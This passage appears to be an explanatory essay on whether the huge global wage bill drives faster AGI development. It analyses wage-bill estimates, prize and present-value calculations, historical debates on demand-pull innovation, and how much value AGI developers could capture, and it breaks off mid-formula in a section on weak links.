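# The value of human labour as an incentive to build AGI, and whether large markets bring breakthroughs sooner

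## What is the argument from the value of labour to the arrival of AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do essentially all the work people do for pay. Nobody has built one, but several of the world's largest companies are trying, and one common reason for expecting them to succeed is mainly economic. Employers worldwide pay workers around $60 trillion a year. A company that sold the same work done by machines could collect part of that sum. On this view, investors will keep funding attempts until one works, and this will happen soon because the reward is so large.

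People who want very different things from AI start from this idea. The $60 trillion figure appears in an announcement by Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that builds simulated workplaces where AI systems can learn to do jobs. They called the market "absurdly large" and hope to automate the whole economy as soon as possible. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) wants governments to prevent AGI, but he also argues that AGI could replace workers one for one, so even a fraction of the world's labour costs would bring its makers trillions of dollars a year. According to Shortform's podcast summary *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025), the computer scientist Stuart Russell speaks of a "quadrillion dollar magnet".

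### A few definitions

Writers define AGI differently. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", a definition that BlueDot, which teaches courses on AI safety, quotes in an article on the rewards of automation. *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, from the research group Epoch AI, uses a stricter definition, a technology that can replace workers in every task, including physical ones. Many forecasters count only cognitive work, the kind a person can do at a computer. The choice of definition affects both when AGI would arrive and the total wages at stake, which include a plumber's only if AGI can do physical work.

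The wage bill is everything paid to workers in a year, in one country or in the world. The prize is the profit a developer could expect from succeeding. It can be far smaller than the wage bill, because customers and competitors may get most of the benefit. A research direction is a family of methods that people pursue towards a goal. Large language models, which learn by predicting text, are the leading example in AI today.

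The hazard rate of a breakthrough is the chance per unit of time that it happens, given that it has not happened yet. As an illustration, if the hazard rate for AGI were a constant 5 percent a year, the chance of AGI within ten years would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. At 10 percent a year, it would be about 65 percent. Anyone who believes that money brings AGI sooner believes that money raises this rate.

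The market-size elasticity is the percentage change in innovation that follows a 1 percent change in the expected size of the market. If it equals 1, doubling the market doubles innovation. If it equals 0.5, doubling the market brings about 41 percent more innovation, and if it equals zero, market size has no effect. Economists usually measure innovation by counting things such as patents or new drugs, so it takes further assumptions to conclude that a larger market would bring a particular invention sooner.

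### Four premises

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. The prize for building AGI is enormous.
2. An enormous prize draws money and talent into the attempt.
3. More money and talent bring the breakthrough sooner.
4. If one research direction fails, the same money finds another.

Together, these four claims are supposed to show that AGI will arrive soon, whichever line of research turns out to be right. But any one of them can be false while the other three are true.

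Nobody disputes that wages are large, but today's wages may overstate what a company could earn from AGI, because they are the price of work in a world where only people can do it. Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which computers can perform all economically valuable work. As computing power expands in his model, wages converge to the cost of the computing resources needed to reproduce what a worker does, and the labour share, the fraction of national income that goes to workers, falls towards zero. A company selling machine labour would face the same falling price. If several companies reached AGI at about the same time, society might gain a great deal while the companies that had paid for the research gained relatively little.

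A large prize can also fail to attract investors. Human labour was enormously valuable throughout the twentieth century, yet Aguirre notes that until about five years before he wrote, AI was largely an academic subject pursued out of curiosity. Investors care about the prize multiplied by the chance of winning it, and for a long time that chance looked negligible.

The argument also assumes that more spending will bring AGI sooner. Aguirre puts the present effort at several times the cost of the Apollo programme and tens of times that of the Manhattan Project, with thousands of the best technical people involved, and concludes, "We should not bet on failure." Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the founders of Mechanize, doubts that money buys results so reliably. He argues that few people can push the frontier of AI forward, and cites a researcher who turned down a billion-dollar offer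 from Meta, which reportedly then raised it by half. When companies bid for the same few people, some of the extra money goes into higher pay and adds no research. Drago also grants that heavy spending on AI has gone "pretty well so far", so his point weakens the premise but does not refute it.

If the first approach fails, investors may leave the field instead of funding another, and the alternative may depend on science that nobody has done yet.

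It is easy to be too confident in an argument that needs four premises to be true. Someone who gives each premise an 80 percent chance, and treats them as independent, should be only 41 percent confident in all four. This limits how much confidence in the arrival of AGI can rest on this argument, but it isn't an estimate of the chance of AGI, which could arrive for reasons that have little to do with wages.

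### Attempt, success and date

People draw three conclusions from the value of human labour: that companies will try to build AGI, that somebody will eventually succeed, and that somebody will succeed by a given date. Only the third is about timing, but people often move from one conclusion to the next without noticing.

BlueDot's article argues carefully for the modest conclusion. It puts the possible reward at almost half of all wages in developed countries, and uses this to explain why companies are trying to build AGI. A footnote adds that the article makes no claim about whether AGI is technically feasible. The modest conclusion needs only the first two premises, and there is now little left to dispute, since OpenAI's charter includes the aim of building AGI.

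The founders of Mechanize make the least qualified claim that efforts to build AGI will eventually succeed. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that physical constraints and "unavoidable economic incentives" have largely fixed the course of technology, and that full automation will come whatever anyone decides. They consider two apparent counterexamples, nuclear power and human cloning. Countries could restrict nuclear power, they say, because coal and gas did the same job at a similar price, and cloning would take many decades to give anyone a competitive advantage. They conclude that neither case shows that people can forgo a technology whose advantages are quick and overwhelming.

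Drago objects that nothing could count against this claim. If a technology arrives, defenders of the claim can call its advantage decisive, and if it doesn't, they can say that the advantage was too small or that too little time has passed. The objection has some force against the general law, but less against the narrower point that many companies and governments would want AGI badly. In any case, the essay gives no date, so "inevitable" could mean 2030 or 2130.

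The Mechanize announcement gives no date for AGI. Its founders believed in the $60 trillion prize strongly enough to start a company on it, but the timelines they gave elsewhere are longer than that figure might suggest. Nine days after the announcement, Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, gave a median of about 20 years until AI could do all remote work, which is less than AGI in the full sense. He put the chance of this happening within ten years at around 30 percent. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is still 30 years away* introduced him and Besiroglu as having "2045+ timelines".

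Erdil reached his number by estimating the pay for remote work worldwide, at roughly $20 trillion a year, and projecting when AI revenue would reach that level, using the sales of the chip maker NVIDIA as his guide. This would take seven or eight years if sales kept multiplying at their past rate, but centuries if they grew by the same dollar amount each quarter, as they had since early 2023. He settled on a path in between, and a separate estimate of the computing power needed to match the world's human brains also pointed to about 20 years. In the revenue calculation, a larger wage bill would, other things equal, put the date further off, because AI revenue would have to grow more to match it.

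Forecasts have also moved in both directions, which news about AI can explain but the wage bill cannot, because world pay changes by only a few percent a year. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* compared the dates that well-known forecasters published between 2023 and April 2026. Most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025. Several then moved them later during 2025, and everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier again.

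Unlike the chatbots of 2023, AI systems in late 2026 work as agents that carry out long series of steps on a computer. They can often complete very large software projects when the result is easy to check, according to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering). Its author nearly doubled his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, from around 15 percent to a little under 30, in large part because of these software results. AI systems still have trouble with messier work, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, which describes trials where AI managers of a real café and a real shop had to cope with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

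### Demand-pull and technology-push

Decades before anyone tried to sell AGI, economists were debating whether innovation is driven mainly by what buyers would pay for (demand-pull) or by what science has made possible (technology-push).

The classic evidence for demand-pull comes from American railways. In *Changes in Industry and in the State of Knowledge*, Schmookler (1962) compared railway patents with railway investment and railway share prices, which he took as a measure of expected profit. The three rose and fell together over about a century. Share prices peaked in 1908, investment in 1911 and patents in 1912. Patents usually changed direction one to three years after investment did, so new inventions probably did not set off the waves of investment. Schmookler also checked a list of about 250 important railway inventions, in case these came before investment and only minor ones followed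 it, but found no clear lead there either.

Schmookler's explanation was that inventors respond to sales. A better brake with a given share of the market earns more when railways are buying many carriages, so its maker tries harder to finish it. Scherer (1982), in *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention*, reports that Schmookler later compared up to 23 industries and found that the number of patents on equipment for an industry was roughly proportional to the industry's investment (an elasticity close to 1). Scherer's own test used the patents of 443 large corporations and covered far more industries. He found an elasticity of about 0.69, which means that an industry with twice the investment has about 60 percent more patents. The fit was also looser than in Schmookler's sample, and looser still for inventions of new materials.

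Schmookler himself stated that the fundamental inventions that establish an industry must come first, and his railway evidence concerns only what came afterwards. How far these results apply to AGI therefore depends largely on whether AGI is more like an improvement to an existing technology, such as a better brake, or a founding invention, such as the first locomotive. AI companies already have products and paying customers, which favours the first view. If AGI needs an idea that nobody has had, the railway patents offer little guidance.

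Medicine is the standard counterexample. Mokyr (1997), in *Induced Technical Innovation and Medical History*, points out that people have always badly wanted to avoid pain and keep their children alive. If demand alone could produce inventions, it should have done so in medicine. Yet he finds remarkably little medical progress before 1800, and judges that people in 1850 could understand, avoid and cure disease little better than in the time of the second-century physician Galen. The few successes led to little further progress. European doctors had quinine for malaria from the late seventeenth century, but they also gave it for other fevers, against which it was useless. Edward Jenner introduced vaccination against smallpox in 1798, and almost a century passed before anyone conquered another disease by vaccination. Mokyr's explanation builds on the economist Nathan Rosenberg's point that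 demand can produce a technique only where the technological capability exists.

Rosenberg had made the same case with David Mowery in *The influence of market demand upon innovation* (Mowery and Rosenberg, 1979), which reviewed a group of studies that had called market demand the dominant influence on innovation, and found many of their conclusions invalid. One fault was that the studies defined "demand" so broadly that it included influences that had little to do with markets. Mowery and Rosenberg held that demand and supply are both crucial, and objected to explaining innovation by demand alone or by technology-push alone. Schmookler was also less one-sided than his reputation suggests. He wrote of "a chronic tendency of technology to lag behind demand".

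The Mechanize essay bases its conclusion on incentives, but much of its historical evidence supports the technology-push side of this older dispute. It cites Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, whose lawyers filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876, and the two men who independently found the modern way of smelting aluminium in 1886. It adds that enough computing power to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, became available only around 2020, and that OpenAI trained it two years later. If inventions appear soon after their prerequisites do, then their timing depends on the prerequisites, and a larger reward helps only to the extent that it makes those available sooner. Money can plainly do that for computing power, since companies can order more chips. It is much less clear that money can do so for a scientific idea of the kind the doctors of 1800 lacked.

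## How large is the wage bill, and how is a prize calculated from it?

Barnett and colleagues published the world figure of $60 trillion a year in April 2025 without citing a source. They also put total pay in the United States at around $18 trillion a year, and gave no method for either number. Anyone can check the world figure using two statistics that international agencies publish, the labour share and gross domestic product (GDP), which is the market value of all the final goods and services produced in a year.

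### World output times the labour share

World GDP at market exchange rates was $111.6 trillion in 2024 and $118.2 trillion in 2025, according to the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), published by the International Monetary Fund. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, estimates the labour share. Its latest figures, in the United Nations' *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026), put the global share at 52.6 percent in 2025, down slightly from 53.0 percent in 2015. For 2025 the wage bill was therefore about:

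$118.2 trillion × 0.526 = $62.2 trillion

The same share applied to 2024, the last full year before the Mechanize announcement, gives $58.7 trillion. The founders' figure was about right.

The total has grown since. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), a graphic based on the IMF's October forecasts, puts world GDP above $128 trillion in 2026. If the labour share has not changed, the wage bill is now around $67 trillion. Much of the increase comes from prices and exchange rates. In 2025, for example, world output rose by 5.9 percent in dollars, but the IMF's measure of real growth at market exchange rates was only 2.9 percent.

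The American figure of $18 trillion also looks reasonable. It would be 55 percent of US GDP in 2026, which the same graphic lists as $32.6 trillion, and a somewhat larger share in early 2025, when the economy was smaller.

The 2025 wage bill averages about $17,000 for each of the world's 3.6 billion workers. Americans are a small minority of those workers but receive about 30 percent of the pay in the Mechanize figures. A machine that cost $20,000 a year to run would be much cheaper than a typical American employee but more expensive than the average worker worldwide. Much of the wage bill is therefore out of reach for sellers of machine labour until the machines are very cheap to run.

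The wage bill is much larger when incomes are converted at purchasing power parity instead of market exchange rates. A haircut costs far less in India than in Switzerland, and purchasing power parity adjusts for this by counting the same haircut as equally valuable in both places. The IMF puts world output in 2025 at $210.3 trillion on this basis, which makes the wage bill about $111 trillion. This is the better measure of how much workers can buy with their pay. Market exchange rates are more useful for calculating a prize, because a company that sells machine labour in India receives rupees and has to change them into dollars at the market rate.

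The ILO appears to use purchasing power parity when it combines countries into a global labour share, since it reports the fall since 2015 as $196 per worker in purchasing power parity terms. If so, multiplying its share by GDP at market rates gives only an approximate wage bill, because rich countries should count for more at market rates. The error is probably small. A labour share two percentage points higher or lower would change the 2025 wage bill by about $2.4 trillion.

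### What counts as pay

The labour share covers more than wages. The ILO's *SDG indicator metadata* (2024) includes payments in kind and employers' social insurance contributions in employees' compensation. This measure leaves out payroll taxes that employers owe on top of wages, so it slightly understates what an employer would save by replacing someone. Unpaid volunteer work counts as zero. The $60 trillion also excludes the value of unpaid cooking, cleaning and care, much of which could presumably be done by a machine that could do every paid job.

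Self-employed people's labour income is harder to measure. A farmer's income is partly payment for work and partly a return on land and equipment, and records don't separate the two. To count only the payment for work, the ILO uses household surveys to estimate what self-employed people earn for their work relative to employees, taking account of their sector, occupation, education and age. It then adds their estimated labour income to employees' compensation.

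This step can change the labour share substantially. Suppose a country has 60 employees who earn $10,000 each, 40 self-employed workers, and a GDP of $1.5 million. Counting only the employees' pay gives a labour share of 40 percent. If the self-employed earn as much for their work as employees do, the share is 67 percent. If the surveys suggest that they earn only 60 percent as much, it is 56 percent.

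Self-employment is more common in poorer countries, so leaving it out would lower the world total and distort comparisons between countries. But the estimate depends on the model. The ILO warns that its adjustment for self-employment can produce "sizeable differences" from national figures, and it uses statistical methods to fill in missing data for some countries. GDP itself may also miss informal and illegal activity. The wage bill is therefore uncertain by at least a few trillion dollars, but this makes little difference to the argument, which depends only on the wage bill being very large.

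### How much of this work could AI do?

The founders of Mechanize expect most of the value of AI to come from ordinary jobs, and less from the "geniuses in a data center" that some AI companies talk about. But Besiroglu said the company's "immediate focus" was white-collar work, which needs no robots (Dyos, 2025, *A tech founder is getting skewered online*).

Erdil's estimate of $20 trillion a year for remote work, from the forecast described earlier, is a third of the Mechanize total. *How many jobs can be done at home?* (2020), by the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman, gives a more detailed estimate for the United States. It uses surveys of what each occupation involves to rule out jobs that require, for instance, working outdoors or operating heavy machinery. It finds that 37 percent of jobs can be done entirely from home, and that these jobs account for 46 percent of wages because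 they pay better than average. That share of the $18 trillion would be about $8.3 trillion a year.

Dingel and Neiman were writing during the pandemic and wanted to know which jobs could continue in a lockdown. This isn't quite the same as asking which jobs a computer could do. They classed most jobs in education as possible from home, but a school that can teach by video for a few months may still need people to look after the children.

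OpenAI arrived at a smaller sum in 2025 when it built GDPval, a test of AI on realistic professional tasks. It chose 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP, favouring occupations with large total pay and mainly digital work. People in these occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks, such as drafting a legal brief or preparing a spreadsheet, and other professionals compared the AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which.

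The $3 trillion is the total pay of everyone in the 44 occupations, whatever share of their work the test covers, so it doesn't measure the value of work that AI can already do. Registered nurses are on the list, for example, and much of their work can't be handed over as a document. An AI system could pass every task in GDPval and still be unable to replace most nurses. The total also excludes the hundreds of occupations that OpenAI left out, and AI can do some of the work in those too.

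Researchers led by Ayush Chopra at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tried to avoid the first problem by counting skills. Their Iceberg Index (2025) breaks occupations down into skills and adds up the wages attached to those that overlap with what existing AI tools can do. They put the total at 11.7 percent of US wage value, or about $1.2 trillion a year. Computing and technology jobs, where the use of AI was most visible, accounted for only about $211 billion of this, or 2.2 percent of US wage value. The rest was mostly in administration, finance and professional services.

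The index measures what AI could technically perform. It doesn't forecast job losses, since a worker who no longer has to write reports may still be needed for everything else. It covers the tools of 2025, and AI has become considerably more capable since. The index is based on a total US labour market of $9.4 trillion, about half of Mechanize's $18 trillion, probably because it counts wages without employers' contributions and leaves out most self-employed people. If the same 11.7 percent applied to the $18 trillion, the exposed work would be worth about $2.1 trillion.

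AI companies have begun to use this kind of sum to attract investors. In August 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was preparing to tell investors that its total addressable market was worth more than $30 trillion (cited in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’*). A total addressable market is the yearly revenue a company would have if it made every sale in its market. Anthropic reportedly based its estimate on all the work that AI models could do, rather than on existing software spending.

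As an estimate of what people are paid for work that AI might eventually do, $30 trillion is high but not impossible. Fred Hickey, who writes an investment newsletter, called the figure absurd because it is nearly as large as US GDP. But Anthropic can sell to the whole world, and the figure is less than half of the world's wage bill.

But Anthropic's number is a poor guide to what the company will earn. Nolan recalls that in 2019 Uber claimed a market of $6 trillion by putting a value on every mile people travelled by car or public transport worldwide. Alex Brunicki, a venture capitalist she interviewed, expects professional investors to treat Anthropic's number as something like a mission statement and to make their own forecasts from its contracts and products. Anthropic reportedly aims for nearly $200 billion in annual sales by the end of the decade, less than 1 percent of the market it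 describes.

### From yearly pay to a present value

All of these are sums per year. A developer who succeeded could collect income for many years, so the prize is a present value, which allows for the fact that money later is worth less than money now. At a discount rate of 5 percent, $105 in a year's time is worth $100 today. For a constant income of C a year that starts next year and never stops, at a discount rate of r, the present value is:

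PV = C/(1 + r) + C/(1 + r)² + C/(1 + r)³ + … = C/r

A permanent income is worth 20 times its yearly amount at a 5 percent discount rate, and 10 times at 10 percent. The whole $60 trillion wage bill, continued forever, therefore has a present value of $1,200 trillion at 5 percent and $600 trillion at 10 percent. A lower rate suits a government weighing benefits to society, while investors in a risky new technology usually want a higher one.

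The sellers' yearly revenue would be roughly the wage bill multiplied by the share of work that the machines do and by their price relative to a human wage. If machines did a third of all paid work at a quarter of today's pay, their sellers would take in $60 trillion × 1/3 × 1/4, or $5 trillion a year, only part of which would be profit.

The present value also depends on when the income starts. A delay of T years divides the present value by (1 + r)ᵀ. At a discount rate of 10 percent, a profit of $1 trillion a year is worth $10 trillion today if it starts next year, and about $570 billion if it starts 30 years after that. At 5 percent, the same delay reduces the value from $20 trillion to about $4.6 trillion.

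This makes it hard to infer the date of AGI from the size of the prize, because calculating the prize already requires a guess about the date. The prize is large today only if investors expect AGI fairly soon. A twentieth-century investor who thought AGI was 50 years away, and wanted a return of 10 percent a year, would have divided its eventual value by 117 before considering the chance of failure.

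### Russell's $13.5 quadrillion

Stuart Russell starts from living standards instead of wages. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, imagines that general-purpose AI raises everyone on Earth to a standard of living that people in a developed country would consider respectable. He sets this, "somewhat arbitrarily", at the level of someone richer than 88 percent of Americans. World GDP would have to rise from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year, almost tenfold. The gain is $674 trillion a year, and at a discount rate of 5 percent its present value is:

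$674 trillion / 0.05 = $13,480 trillion, or about $13.5 quadrillion

(A quadrillion is a thousand trillion.) Russell calls this a net present value, but it is the full gain in output divided by the discount rate, so it leaves out the cost of the data centres, robots and factories the world would need.

It also assumes that the whole gain arrives at once. If the technology is phased in over ten years, Russell puts the value at $9.4 quadrillion, and over twenty years at $6.8 quadrillion. The full gain would be worth about the same if it arrived all at once after roughly 7 or 14 years, respectively. A gain that grew by the same dollar amount each year would be worth more, about $10.9 quadrillion over ten years and $8.8 quadrillion over twenty. Russell's lower figures therefore imply that most of the gain comes late in the period, as it would if GDP grew by a similar percentage every year.

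The discount rate matters just as much. At 10 percent, the immediate gain is worth $6.7 quadrillion, half of Russell's main figure. Growth pushes the other way. If the gain itself grows at a rate g each year after the first, the formula becomes:

PV = C/(r − g)

This works only if g is smaller than r. Otherwise the sum is infinite, which is a sign that the formula no longer describes anything an investor could use. For a first-year gain of $674 trillion, the results are:

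| Yearly growth of the gain | Present value at 5 percent | Present value at 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | $13.5 quadrillion | $6.7 quadrillion |
| 2 percent | $22.5 quadrillion | $8.4 quadrillion |
| 3 percent | $33.7 quadrillion | $9.6 quadrillion |
| 4 percent | $67.4 quadrillion | $11.2 quadrillion |

Raising growth from zero to 4 percent multiplies the calculated prize by five at a 5 percent discount rate, but increases it by only about two thirds at a 10 percent rate. The result depends more on guesses about the distant future when the discount rate is lower.

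Growth could also make the gain smaller, because the world economy would keep growing without AGI. At 3 percent a year, close to the growth the IMF projects for the next few years, world GDP would rise from $76 trillion to $750 trillion in about 77 years. If AGI brought that level immediately but added nothing beyond it, the gain would shrink each year and vanish after 77 years. At a 5 percent discount rate, its present value would be about $11.6 quadrillion. This is only 14 percent below Russell's figure, because ordinary growth would take decades to catch up and gains that far off are heavily discounted.

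Russell's starting point is also out of date. With world GDP at $128 trillion and the same target of $750 trillion, the present value at 5 percent falls to $12.4 quadrillion. But prices and American incomes have risen too, so the target should be higher. If world GDP had to rise by the same multiple as in Russell's calculation, the present value would be $22.7 quadrillion. The calculation supports a statement like "many quadrillions of dollars, if it works", but not a figure as precise as $13.5 quadrillion.

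Russell thought this number explained the huge investment in AI, and he described the momentum as apparently unstoppable. But he did not use the number to predict a date. In the same essay, he argued that general-purpose AI needed conceptual breakthroughs, which he called inherently unpredictable. He quoted John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, who said in 1977, "What you want is 1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project". McCarthy wanted the Einsteins first, and guessed it would take between five and 500 years. Russell wrote in 2022 that this was still true. AI has advanced a great deal since then, and he might choose a narrower range today.

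### What labour costs and what more labour could add

Russell's gain of $674 trillion a year is about 11 times the Mechanize figure of $60 trillion a year. Russell's prize of $13.5 quadrillion is 225 times the Mechanize figure, but it is a present value, so it should not be compared directly with a yearly amount.

The remaining difference comes from what the two numbers measure. The wage bill is the cost of the work people do now. If machines did exactly the same work and nothing else changed, the world would produce no more, and the $60 trillion would go to somebody other than the workers. Russell's figure is the value of the extra output the world would produce if it had far more labour than today. His machines build houses, run farms and cook dinners that people can't currently afford. The founders of Mechanize also predict "explosive economic growth" and new goods and services, but their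 $60 trillion doesn't include this extra output.

Russell assumes that general-purpose AI could achieve the next tenfold increase in world GDP per person without other revolutionary inventions, by using existing technology more effectively and on a larger scale. The last tenfold increase took 190 years, from 1820 to 2010, and required railways, electricity, cars, computers and much else. He notes that land, human attention and perhaps raw materials would become relatively more expensive, and that companies or countries might hoard the technology, but his calculation makes no deduction for these possible obstacles.

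Neither figure measures what buyers would spend on machine labour, which depends on how much more labour they would buy at a lower price. Suppose machines could do any job for a tenth of today's wage. If people bought five times as much work as they do now, their spending would halve from $60 trillion a year to $30 trillion. If they bought 20 times as much, it would double to $120 trillion. Sales of a future AGI industry could therefore be lower or higher than today's wage bill.

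## How much of that value could a developer keep?

Customers and competitors may get most of the benefit of AGI, so a developer's prize for building it depends on the captured share. This is the fraction of an invention's total benefit that its maker keeps as profit.

Suppose a machine that costs $5,000 a year to run can do a job that now pays $50,000 a year. If the worker finds another job at the same pay, society gains $45,000 a year. A developer with no rivals might rent the machine out for $20,000 a year. It would then keep $15,000, a captured share of one third, and the employer would save $30,000. If a rival brings out a similar machine and the price drops to $6,000, society still gains $45,000, but the developer keeps only $1,000, or about 2 percent of the gain.

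The share of that value an AGI developer could keep would depend on how far the price of machine labour fell, how many companies sold it, what else the economy still needed, and how much governments took.

### The price of machine labour

If machines did all $60 trillion of today's paid work at a tenth of the human wage, their sellers would take in $6 trillion a year, before costs. One way to think about the eventual price of machine work is Restrepo's model, in which wages converge to the cost of the computing that could replace the worker.

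In the model, one unit of a given kind of work takes either one worker or α units of computing power. The total amount of that work is therefore:

X = L + Q/α

L is the number of workers doing the work and Q is the computing power devoted to it. Before AGI, α is infinite for many kinds of work, because no amount of computing can do them. Restrepo defines AGI as the knowledge that makes α finite for all of them. From then on, no employer has to pay a worker more than the price of α units of computing. If a job takes 1,000 units and each costs $20 a year, the wage can't stay above $20,000 a year.

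Restrepo separates bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, from supplementary work, such as hospitality and live performance. The economy can't keep growing unless bottleneck work grows too, and computers eventually take on all of it. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves, but only if they do it for less than the computing would cost.

This ceiling on wages isn't necessarily low. In the model, computing power always has other valuable uses, so it never becomes worthless. Restrepo shows that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI if computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. Some workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they produce today, so an efficient economy must get at least that much from them. On these assumptions, the average wage could not fall to a tenth of its present level. It might if people and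 machines also had to compete for land or energy, though Restrepo expects AGI to help expand the supply of both.

Restrepo's model is more discouraging for developers than for workers. As the labour share falls towards zero, nearly all income goes to the owners of computing power. The company that discovered how to build AGI earns nothing for doing so, because Restrepo assumes competitive markets and treats AGI as knowledge that everyone can use. In reality, a company could keep its methods secret and charge for access to its AGI. But once rivals had worked out those methods, it would earn about as much as any other data centre owner.

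The price might stay high for some years if computing power were scarce. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that all the world's computers together could manage about 10²¹, enough to match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. That total is from early 2023 and is now well out of date. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped computing power equal to 2 million of NVIDIA's H100 chips in the third quarter of 2026. At roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second per H100, that is about 2 × 10²¹ from one supplier in three months. That would still match at most 200,000 brains, and the world has 3.6 billion workers. If AGI needed as much computing power as a brain, the first sellers would have far too little to replace everyone and could charge close to a human wage. If it needed much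 less, the price could fall quickly.

The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen very fast. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill over three years. It fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model could do the same for 0.04 cents a question.

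*The Price of Progress* (2025), by contrast, estimates that prices fall five- to tenfold a year, and cites earlier estimates from about threefold to a thousandfold, depending on the test and the level of performance. Even a fivefold fall is very fast for a company that hopes to rely on one product for its income. At 13-fold a year, a service that sold for $50,000 would sell for about $3,800 after one year and $300 after two.

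However, one reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that real work involves costs beyond those of reaching a test score, including failed attempts, checking, and a person who approves the result. The reader expected the cost of all this to fall much more slowly. Another reader, Nils Lehr, asked how much of the decline was a subsidy from investors, who have let AI companies make large losses. If investors stopped covering these losses, prices might fall more slowly or even rise for a time.

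Roodman and Bye also found that prices fall fastest for new capabilities, by 66 percent a quarter at first and by 32 percent a quarter two years later. They suggest that the first company to reach a level of performance can briefly charge extra, until competition and better technology bring the price down.

### Competition

In the best-known estimate of the captured share, the Yale economist William Nordhaus calculated in 2004 that American innovators kept about 2 percent of the total benefit of their inventions between 1948 and 2001. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), he added estimates for major industries and again concluded that producers kept only a tiny fraction. (Schumpeterian profits are the extra profits a company makes by innovating.) An alchemist who learned to turn lead into gold would be in a similar position, because the price of gold would fall as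 he sold more of it, and fall further once others learned the method.

Nordhaus started from the idea that an invention lowers the cost of making something. At first the innovator can hold the price above the new cost and keep the difference. As others copy the invention, the price falls and customers get the benefit. If innovators kept much of the gain, profits should rise noticeably when productivity grows quickly. Nordhaus found only a weak pattern of this kind in data on American businesses outside farming. He estimated that innovators kept around 7 percent of the benefit at first, and that this share then shrank by around 20 percent a year.

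These two numbers are enough to get close to his result. If an invention brings society a benefit of B every year, the present value of that benefit at a discount rate of r is B/r. Profits that start at 0.07B and shrink by 20 percent a year have a present value of 0.07B/(r + 0.2). Dividing one by the other gives:

captured share = 0.07 × r/(r + 0.2)

At a discount rate of 10 percent, the developer captures 2.3 percent of the total benefit. The figure is low both because the developer's starting share is small and because copying is fast. A developer that kept half the benefit in its first year, and whose share then fell by the same 20 percent a year, would capture about 17 percent.

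The 2 percent figure is an average over all kinds of productivity growth, including improvements that no company owned, so it is not a reliable forecast for AGI. Some inventors kept a far larger share. Nordhaus measured business profits, so he would have missed gains that companies paid to inventors as salaries. His data also end in 2001, before most of the growth of the largest internet companies. An AGI developer might keep more than the average innovator because very few companies can afford the data centres, or because it could use its own AGI to stay ahead in research. It could also use the system to run its own businesses instead of selling access.

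So far, though, AI companies have found it hard to stay far ahead of their rivals. Some rivals release open models, which anyone can download and run without paying the developer. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the best models of any kind. A company that stopped improving its product would soon be competing with free models of similar quality.

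A short lead is worth much less than a permanent one. At a discount rate of 10 percent, a profit of $1 trillion a year is worth $10 trillion if it lasts forever, $3.8 trillion if it lasts five years, and $0.9 trillion if it lasts one. A developer can renew its lead with a better model, but it has to pay for the research each time, and customers have to want the improvement. An employer who needs ordinary bookkeeping has little reason to pay extra for a system that can also prove theorems.

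Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, thinks the threat from open models is smaller than it looks. The leading companies' models are also becoming much cheaper to run at any given level of performance, so an open model has to keep improving to compete. This is a good reason to expect the leading companies to keep their customers, but a weaker reason to expect large profits, because they keep those customers partly by charging them less.

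Anthropic and OpenAI had large sales and large costs in 2026. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic earned about $14 million in revenue per employee and OpenAI about $6.5 million, more than any technology company in the Forbes list of the world's 2,000 largest public companies. High revenue per employee is a weaker sign of profit at an AI company than at a law firm, where salaries are the main cost, because AI companies also spend enormous sums on computing. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, Epoch AI estimates, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023.

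Competition could be fiercer because most of the cost of a data centre comes up front. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip but only $0.9 billion a year to operate. Once it is built, the owner does better to rent it out at any price above the operating cost than to leave it idle. If companies built too many, prices could fall far below what owners needed to recover their investment. In late 2026, however, demand for AI chips exceeded supply. A shortage supports prices, but it also lets chip makers take a larger share of the money.

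### Weak links

An AI system that did half of all work for free would not make the economy infinitely productive, because someone would still have to do the other half. Economists call the tasks that hold back the rest weak links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of desktop computer users, who have 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive, because people still have to decide what to calculate.

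How much the weak links matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily the economy can use more of one kind of work to make up for less of another. If σ is 0.5 and one task becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to the others, buyers use about 0.5 percent more of it relative to the others. A standard formula for total output Y, made from tasks Y₁, Y₂ and so on, is:

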